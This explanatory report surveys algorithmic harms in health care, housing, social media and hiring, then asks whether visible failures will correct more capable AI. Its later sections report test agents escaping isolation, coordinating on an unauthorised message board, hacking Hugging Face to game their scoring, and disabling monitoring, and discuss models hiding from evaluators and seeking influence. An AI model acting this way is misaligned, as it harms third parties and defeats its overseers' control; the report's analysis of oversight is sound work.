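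### A health-care algorithm that ranked patients by cost

Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. This help is expensive, so they use software to pick the patients likely to need it most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested one of these products at a large academic hospital. The product was Optum's Impact Pro, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*.

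The software predicted each patient's future health-care costs and treated a high cost as a sign of great need. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one sees doctors regularly and costs $8,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $5,000. Software that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the first patient as needier. Black patients were more often in the second patient's position because they had less access to care.

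Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Removing the disparity entirely would have raised the Black share of patients getting help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also tested a practical change, training a model to predict chronic conditions instead of costs, which had a smaller effect. Black patients made up 26.7% of that model's top 3%, compared with 14.1% for a model they trained to predict costs.

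Patients who never got a call from a nurse had no reason to know that the programme existed, let alone that a place had gone to a healthier patient. The hospital could easily have missed the problem too, since cost looked like a good stand-in for illness by some standard measures of accuracy.

Doctors corrected little of the software's bias, although owners of benefit systems often cite a person's final decision as a safeguard. The software referred patients with scores above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider them for the programme. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those likely to be sickest at each score would have made it 26.9%.

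Outsiders can usually see only what a company's software produces. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the input data and the later health outcomes of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They had no contact with the developer until they finished. The developer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias: Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the software predicted a mix of health and cost, that excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

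That was an experiment, though, and the improved version still had to reach hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported that New York regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. The *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database* lists the algorithm as repaired but has no figures on how many hospitals got the new version. Other companies sell similar products, which together score roughly 200 million Americans a year, and repairing Optum's algorithm does not fix them.

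### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Epic's software scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals were using it when researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it in 2021.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test of Epic's model on the university's own hospital records. Epic had reported accuracy of 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%. These figures are the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, so guessing would achieve 50%. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine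 about eight of them to find one case.

The gap came from how Epic measured success. Its developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A model built this way can appear accurate by "predicting" sepsis that a doctor has already noticed, which doesn't help the patient. The Michigan researchers left out scores the model produced after a clinician had stepped in.

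Epic released its rebuilt sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems. Its accuracy ranged from 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version, so most alerts were still false. The test left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because the new model gives no usable score in the first hour without a blood count.

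The repair also spread slowly. In August 2025 Epic said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Each of Epic's customers had to switch, whereas OpenAI could replace the update that made ChatGPT flatter users for everyone within days.

The concern extends beyond sepsis tools. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own figures. Many hospitals install such tools without testing them on their own patients, so those that rely on the supplier's figures may never discover the difference.

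### RealPage's rent-setting software

YieldStar, RealPage's rent-setting software, dates from 2004, according to the case database. Landlords gave RealPage confidential lease data, which the software used to recommend rents to competing landlords. A tenant saw only the final rent, which could be high for many other reasons.

In October 2022 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of RealPage's pricing software. Its reporters found that ten property managers ran 70% of the flats in one Seattle neighbourhood, and that all ten used the software. Legal experts told them that such arrangements could lead landlords to behave like a cartel.

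Politicians and housing campaigners responded strongly to the story, but the law mattered more than the size of the outcry. American antitrust law forbids competitors to coordinate prices, so lawyers could challenge the data sharing without first proving how much any tenant had overpaid. Renters sued within days, and the Justice Department sued in August 2024. Several cities, beginning with San Francisco, banned landlords from using such software.

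The government's settlement prohibits RealPage from using competitors' sensitive information to set rents, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts, and a court-appointed monitor will check its compliance. Fortune (2025) reported that the company pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing. A judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), though WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina was continuing its own case. The software remains on sale, so this was also a repair rather than a withdrawal.

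Renters will get money from separate settlements, mostly with landlords. Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* reported that dozens of corporate landlords were among the accused. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, quoted a legal expert who called the approval "not the final word necessarily" on pricing algorithms.

The fund covers people who paid rent between October 2018 and November 2025 at a property licensed to use the software, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The start date is four years before the first lawsuits, which matches the usual time limit in federal competition law. Renters whose leases ended in the software's first 14 years get nothing. In December 2024 the White House's economic advisers estimated that pricing algorithms had cost American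 renters $3.8 billion in 2023 alone, or about $70 a month for each affected flat. RealPage disputes that its software raises rents, and any such estimate depends on what rents would have been without the software. If the estimate is roughly right, the whole fund, before lawyers' fees, is less than a tenth of the harm to renters in 2023.

### Social media feeds

Social media companies rank posts with software that predicts what each user will watch, click or comment on. Instagram began doing this in 2016. Users can't tell how a different order would have affected their mood or opinions.

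In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal research from Facebook (now Meta), which owns Instagram. Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied the documents before she left the company. According to one slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The evidence came from surveys of teenagers who already felt bad about their bodies, and Facebook pointed out that girls with other problems more often said that Instagram helped. The surveys could not establish how much harm Instagram caused, but the leak showed that the company had worrying evidence it had not published.

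That month Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram but kept the existing feed. The courts took much longer. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer-protection law. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who had used their products since childhood, and awarded her $6 million in total. Both companies said they would appeal. Even the larger sum is less than Meta's daily revenue, so the verdicts matter mainly for their effect on the thousands of similar claims that were still pending.

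Australia went further in December 2025, when it began requiring large platforms to keep out users under 16. Platforms had closed about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January. Governments in Denmark, Malaysia and elsewhere announced similar plans. An age limit protects only those under it who don't get around it, and leaves the feed unchanged for everyone else, including any adults the ranking harms.

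Access to a company's systems can also produce evidence against a suspected harm. With Meta's cooperation, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change significantly. Critics later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking during part of the study. The experiment also can't show the effect of changing everyone's feed, and it did not address teenagers' mental health. Still, it is better evidence on polarisation than a leaked survey would be.

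That research depended on Meta's permission. Since October 2025, European Union rules have let approved researchers demand certain unpublished data from the largest platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Publishing a system before using it

Missouri's home-care formula is the best example of advance publication preventing harm. The state released its plan for public comment in 2021 and abandoned it in less than a year. The nurses' 1,200 assessments revealed the cuts, and researchers also found logical errors in the formula.

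Missouri's formula used variables from interRAI, which developed Arkansas's formula. But Arkansas had not given proper public notice, and disabled residents lived with the cuts for about two years. What had already happened in Arkansas may also have made the task easier for Missouri's critics, so publication may not fully explain their success.

Publication helps only if people with the right skills have time to respond and the system's owner is willing to listen. In England, a think tank warned about the exam formula before results day, but the government used it anyway.

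Some governments keep algorithm registers, public lists of the systems they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, and the Dutch national government followed in December 2022. If Pittsburgh had kept one, its residents would have learned about the policing forecasts 20 months sooner. But an entry written by the system's owner is unlikely to reveal a fault the owner hasn't noticed, such as the one in Optum's algorithm.

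Registers also work only if officials fill them in. British government departments have had to publish records of certain algorithmic tools since early 2024. In November that year, *The Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered one since the requirement began. The government published a batch of records the following month, which suggests that the press coverage helped bring about compliance. None of the summaries in the case database describes a campaign that started from a register entry, although few registers existed when most of those campaigns began.

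### Required audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses such software must get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75.

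The law sets no minimum ratio. Xiao and colleagues point out that it doesn't require employers to act on audit findings, and that critics say employers can avoid real change by publishing superficial results or adding a human reviewer.

Few employers publish anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because an employer has nothing to publish if it doesn't use the software or decides that the law doesn't cover its software. But outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, which makes the law very hard for them to enforce.

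City officials did little better. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

The city passed the law partly to reveal harms that rejected applicants can't see, then relied on those applicants to report violations. The face recognition audits had a much clearer effect. Outsiders carried them out, and the audits named companies and their error rates.

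### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Haugen's evidence came from Facebook's own files, where no outside audit would have found it. She also filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, alleging that Facebook had misled its investors. American law protects people who report that kind of wrongdoing, but it had no similar protection for an employee who reported only that a feed might be bad for teenagers.

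Whistleblower protection for people who work on AI has grown since then. A California law on the most powerful models, in effect since January 2026, bars developers from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger and requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous way to report one. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

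The California law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It would probably not protect an employee who discovered that a chatbot was making a million users slightly lonelier. Laws like this are designed for sudden disasters, so they may do little about diffuse harm even if companies obey them fully.

The same law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from public-records requests. The office will publish only an anonymised summary, starting in 2027, so there is no public evidence yet of what the reports have achieved.

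The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and public benefits. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the duty could cover discrimination. But *Whose Risks Count?* notes that these reports go to authorities, not the public. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, only four months ago, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them, in many cases until December 2027. A separate reporting duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

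A company can report only the incidents it has noticed. Optum's algorithm worked as designed, and no single score would have looked like a failure, so Optum would have had nothing to report until the researchers compared thousands of patients.

### Why company filings miss harms to society

Publicly traded American companies must also describe their main risks to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* examined whether these descriptions covered the harms that AI systems went on to cause. For each of 1,901 incidents, the researchers checked the filings of the companies that had built or used the system. The test was generous, because a filing passed if it mentioned the same type of risk, out of 24 types, even if it did not describe the incident.

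Company filings had disclosed the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, compared with 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk that filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already mentioned. That same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident.

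The gap in disclosure between system failures and harms to society has widened. The share of system failures missing from filings fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26, while the share of harms to society missing was 99% before 2024 and 96% since. Chance cannot explain the gap. When the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, 29% of the harms to society appeared to have an advance warning in filings, compared with 1% in the real data.

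The likely cause is the rule itself, which requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. A harm matters to investors when it may lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers, which are also the main ways a backlash hurts an owner. If a harm is spread across a whole society, nobody has a strong claim and few customers leave, so the company has little to tell its investors. Disclosure to investors therefore misses many of the same harms that outcry misses.

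Many of the fraud cases involved outsiders misusing a system, for example to run deepfake adverts on Facebook, and the victims bore most of the loss. Company filings omitted fraud risk in 42% of fraud cases. When companies had not mentioned the risk before an incident, they added it afterwards in 25% of fraud cases, compared with 9% of cases across all risks. The researchers suggest that companies catch up on disclosure when they come under pressure.

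A company's size also matters, since an incident that ruins a small firm may be trivial for Alphabet. After an incident, companies revised their filings to mention it specifically in only 1% of cases, and reported it themselves in fewer than 2%.

Disclosure to investors can work when the rules specify what companies must report. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Operators had to list specific violations and deaths whether or not they thought investors would care, while AI companies have no equivalent list of required disclosures.

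The study covers only incidents already in a public database, most of which got there through the news. If filings leave out harms to society that reporters have found, they are unlikely to reveal ones that nobody has noticed. The study also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

### Does evidence work without public pressure?

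Epic rebuilt its model about a year after the Michigan test, without any mass protest. Hospitals wanted a tool that found sepsis, partly because the federal government judges them on it, and Epic wanted to keep those customers. Optum also had little reason to defend a flaw that earned it no money, and it could reduce the flaw by changing what the software predicted. Amsterdam gave up its welfare-fraud model after a trial showed it was no better than caseworkers. In these cases the evidence was enough, or nearly enough, to bring about a change because fixing the problem also served the owner or its customers.

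RealPage and Meta had much more to lose. Landlords paid RealPage for software meant to raise their income, and Meta earns more when people keep scrolling. Evidence alone did not make either company give up the core of its product. RealPage accepted limits only after the Justice Department sued, and Meta was still defending its feeds in court more than four years after Haugen's leak.

A regulator or court can take the place of an angry public, but public attention often affects what regulators do. The Justice Department sued RealPage after a widely read investigation. New York City's hiring law attracted little attention once it was in force, and the city barely enforced it. With so few cases, we can't separate the effect of attention from that of the laws themselves, but legal duties seem weak when the public pays little attention to them.

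*Whose Risks Count?* proposes that public authorities use fines to make harms to society expensive for companies. The maximum fines are high enough to matter, since the AI Act allows up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. But an authority has to find the harm first. The hospitals could find it because they had both the software's scores and the patients' records. A regulator looking for harm to tenants or job applicants would need a legal right to the equivalent data and staff who could analyse it.

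## Whether visible failures will correct more capable AI

Optum could still repair its health-care algorithm after years of biased use, but some researchers fear that more capable AI could fail in ways that nobody can reverse. Others expect visible, limited failures, called *warning shots*, to come first, alert people to the larger danger, and prompt them to act.

### The case for expecting correction

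*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes perhaps the best recent case for optimism. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools where mistakes are dangerous. That would give owners, courts and regulators time to learn from failures. They also expect ordinary engineering to provide much of the control over AI, for example by limiting what a system can access and monitoring what it does.

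Self-driving cars fit this argument. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold the business two years later. Cruise, a General Motors company, lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the next year. Waymo, a rival with a better safety record, kept expanding. Each crash had an obvious victim, it was clear whose car was involved, and passengers could take an ordinary taxi instead.

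The argument is weaker where failures are hard to see or trace. It also depends on people responding before the systems become much more powerful. Robodebt ran for more than four years, while AI companies now release new models every few months.

### Would a warning be enough?

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, was pessimistic about whether governments would act on a warning about AI. Some laboratories make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and Soares thought the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions, should have alerted governments to the risk, whether or not such research caused it. Governments did not ban the research, even though a ban would have been fairly easy because no large industry depended on the work. He expected a warning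 about AI to be even harder to act on because AI has enormous commercial value.

The response to the pandemic has since become a little stronger. In May 2025 a US executive order cut off federal money for some of this research abroad and suspended it at home until officials wrote new rules. But the order came five years after the pandemic began and covered only one country's funding. The record of AI withdrawals supports Soares's premise about cost. Owners who gave in within days usually lost little, while RealPage and Meta defended products that earned them money.

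Governments have responded more firmly to some other disasters. Around 1960, the drug thalidomide caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. American regulators had never approved it, yet in 1962 Congress tightened the safety rules for new drugs and made companies prove that they worked. The defects were otherwise so rare that doctors could trace them to thalidomide, whereas the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. An AI disaster may lead to a comparable law only if its cause is equally clear.

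### Dangers that build up slowly

Some accounts of AI catastrophe involve no single event that could serve as a warning. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control. One arises because it is easier to train a system towards a goal people can measure than towards what they really want. For example, a system might learn to reduce reported crime instead of actual crime. As such systems take over more decisions, the measurements keep improving while the world gets worse, and people gradually lose the ability to tell measured improvement from real improvement.

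In Christiano's other scenario, training produces systems that seek influence. Such a system has a reason to behave well while people test it, because good behaviour earns it more responsibility. Correcting the failures people notice could leave in place the systems that are better at avoiding notice. Eventually many systems might fail together, for instance during a war or natural disaster, after society has come to depend on them too heavily to switch them off.

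The ChatGPT update that flattered users is a small example of the measurement problem, because users' ratings helped cause the flattery. OpenAI fixed it within days, but only after it became ridiculous. Christiano's argument concerns cases in which the ratings stay high and nothing looks ridiculous.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) also questions the focus on sudden events. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity or permanently limit its future. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms, which people usually treat as ethical or social problems, could accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. Manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption might each weaken society's ability to cope with the others. A shock that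 society would once have survived could then cause it to collapse.

The evidence on diffuse harm supports one premise of this argument, that small harms can grow without anyone objecting. But none of the withdrawals shows that such harms combine in the way Kasirzadeh describes, or where a threshold might lie.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific mechanism. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, competition will push each organisation to use it, even if nobody wants the overall result. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, who would then find it harder to protect their place in the economy. The paper argues that people could permanently lose their influence this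 way, even without a sudden advance in AI or any system turning against them.

This would also weaken backlash, which works best when an owner needs something from its critics. English ministers faced angry parents who could vote, and Google needed investigators to trust its satellite pictures. The Australian government did not need the goodwill of welfare recipients, and it resisted for years. These cases support the claim that institutions respond to the people they depend on, but they are not evidence that AI will end that dependence.

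*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because AI companies need power stations, chip factories and investors, which a badly weakened society might fail to provide. Public opposition could also slow AI long before then. Kulveit and colleagues do not consider this loss of power inevitable either, and they call for more research, regulation and international coordination to prevent it.

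### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, which use software tools to do tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had left out some safeguards that its public products have, to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents in isolated environments. But the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. KQED explained that the models had instructions to hack but "were not told to leave the building".

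METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. The software did not include the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack did not improve their scores.

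The direct damage was limited. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets and that Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models or applications. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

OpenAI's staff had already seen smaller warnings. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The security team closed the gaps it knew about and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. The people leading the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board.

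This is evidence for Soares's view, because the people best placed to recognise a warning treated it as a technical fault. It also exposes a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because slow adoption by businesses does not protect against a model that causes harm during testing, before any business can buy it. Their confidence in ordinary engineering has more support. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

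### What OpenAI stopped

An unreleased research model did most of the hacking. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted this model and closed it to researchers. That was a withdrawal, but no customer had ever had access to the model, and OpenAI said the incident had not affected the availability of its products.

OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in one stage of training for models it planned to release in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. It also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold and had not resumed it by 26 August. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

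The pause was partly a response to the break-in, but OpenAI had also found that Astra, another unreleased model, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "critical" level in its safety policy. The policy committed the company to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. If so, a rule written in advance helped bring about changes that in other cases came from public outrage.

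The pause did not turn into a withdrawal. By November, OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis ranked it among the two best models in the world (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026).

The lasting changes were repairs. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with software tools. If the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. But in early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

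The incident also led other companies to look for similar failures. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had breached real systems during tests, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes a similar report from Meta and 19 unauthorised actions that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded in its tests, most by an Anthropic model. This is the best evidence for the optimists, since one visible failure led to the disclosure of several hidden ones.

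Companies can still disagree about what a failure means. Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that its models had the wrong goals. A critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company later retreated from that statement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. A company that attributes a failure to a wrongly configured test can consider the problem solved once it fixes the test, but if the model's goals are at fault, the same model could fail elsewhere.

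Both companies slowed some of their work, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that "neither is stopping".

### The legal response by December

State governments reacted within weeks. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August, after joining other states in a letter demanding transparency (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

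California is suing OpenAI under state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, alleging that the company misled the public about its safety practices and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

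The state also wants US$2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the 700 attacking agents, the penalty would be US$3.5 million, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million Californians whom OpenAI had misled, the penalty would be US$5 billion. The case was less than three weeks old in early December, so it had not yet forced any change.

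According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. This matters whatever the verdict, because if the allegation is true, about two-thirds of the incidents were missing from the public record even after a scandal had drawn attention to the problem.

National law had changed little. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) described three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most capable models, none of which had become law.

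### How the break-in differed from consumer cases

| | Google Earth's image button | OpenAI's break-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility | Anyone could make a fake picture and post it | Only the two companies' staff could see the activity |
| Attribution | The button was in a Google product | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
| Substitute | Google Earth without the button | Older models for customers, but nothing equivalent for the research |
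| Cost of stopping | Small | Delays to OpenAI's most important future products |

Hugging Face was unusually well equipped to notice the attack. Its own security team detected the intrusion and stopped it, and on 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that five days later OpenAI named its own models as the attackers. A small business might not have noticed the attack, or might have blamed human criminals.

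Even the independent investigators depended on OpenAI. They spent six days at its offices and looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the start of their report. They could not question the model that had done most of the hacking. They had too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack and sometimes described the agents' behaviour too favourably. By contrast, outsiders could check the Tessa chatbot's advice by typing in a few questions.

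The investigators also found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to avoid human detection, and that most of their deception was aimed at the scoring software. A system that tried to hide from people might leave fewer traces and could do more damage before anyone was warned.

### Risks that outsiders cannot check

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. If so, this reason for reassurance will disappear as the models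 improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and that an assessment clears 95% of safe models. A favourable result lowers the chance of danger only to 6.6% if the assessment also clears 60% of dangerous models, but to 0.6% if it clears just 5% of them. A reader who sees only the favourable result can't tell which kind of assessment produced it.

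Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists some of these doubts among its limitations. For example, the company's models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, or more often recognise when they are being tested.

The public had less evidence than METR. Jurkovic and colleagues read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. They saw no other internal evidence, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing from it.

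Anthropic has since allowed closer scrutiny. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. METR then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

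Outsiders still can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help competitors. The concern is reasonable, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence was missing. But the public has to trust METR's judgment, whereas anyone could read Tay's tweets.

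After the July break-in, METR also urged AI companies to keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, according to The Decoder. This would help with failures that someone at the company has noticed, but less with a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could lock away its research model because nobody else had a copy. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so others can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer can delete the original files but can't control the copies.

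Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan in 2022 after researchers condemned the model, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously offensive internet forum. People who already had the model could keep using and sharing it. The next year, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model only to approved researchers. Somebody leaked the weights within about a week, and copies kept spreading despite Meta's requests to remove them.

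Even if nearly all users cooperated, a developer could not fully withdraw an open-weight model. If 10,000 people download a model and 99% of them delete it when asked, 100 copies remain, and any one of them can be uploaded again. The developer can't rely on a repair either, because users can choose not to install the corrected version, and they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Some pressure still works. Large platforms can refuse to host a model, courts can punish people who use it to commit crimes, and most users will eventually move to something better. These pressures can greatly reduce ordinary misuse, but they matter less when a single determined user could do serious damage. OpenAI expects open models to match the hacking abilities of its July agents soon.

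Open weights also help critics of AI. Researchers can test an open model without its developer's permission, and a company can't quietly change it between tests. Hugging Face used open models to help contain and reconstruct the July attack. Publishing the weights makes some failures easier to find but much harder to undo. Critics who want to prevent a dangerous model from spreading have to object before its release, as Missouri's critics did with the home-care formula. They can do so only if the developer or a regulator gives them something to examine.
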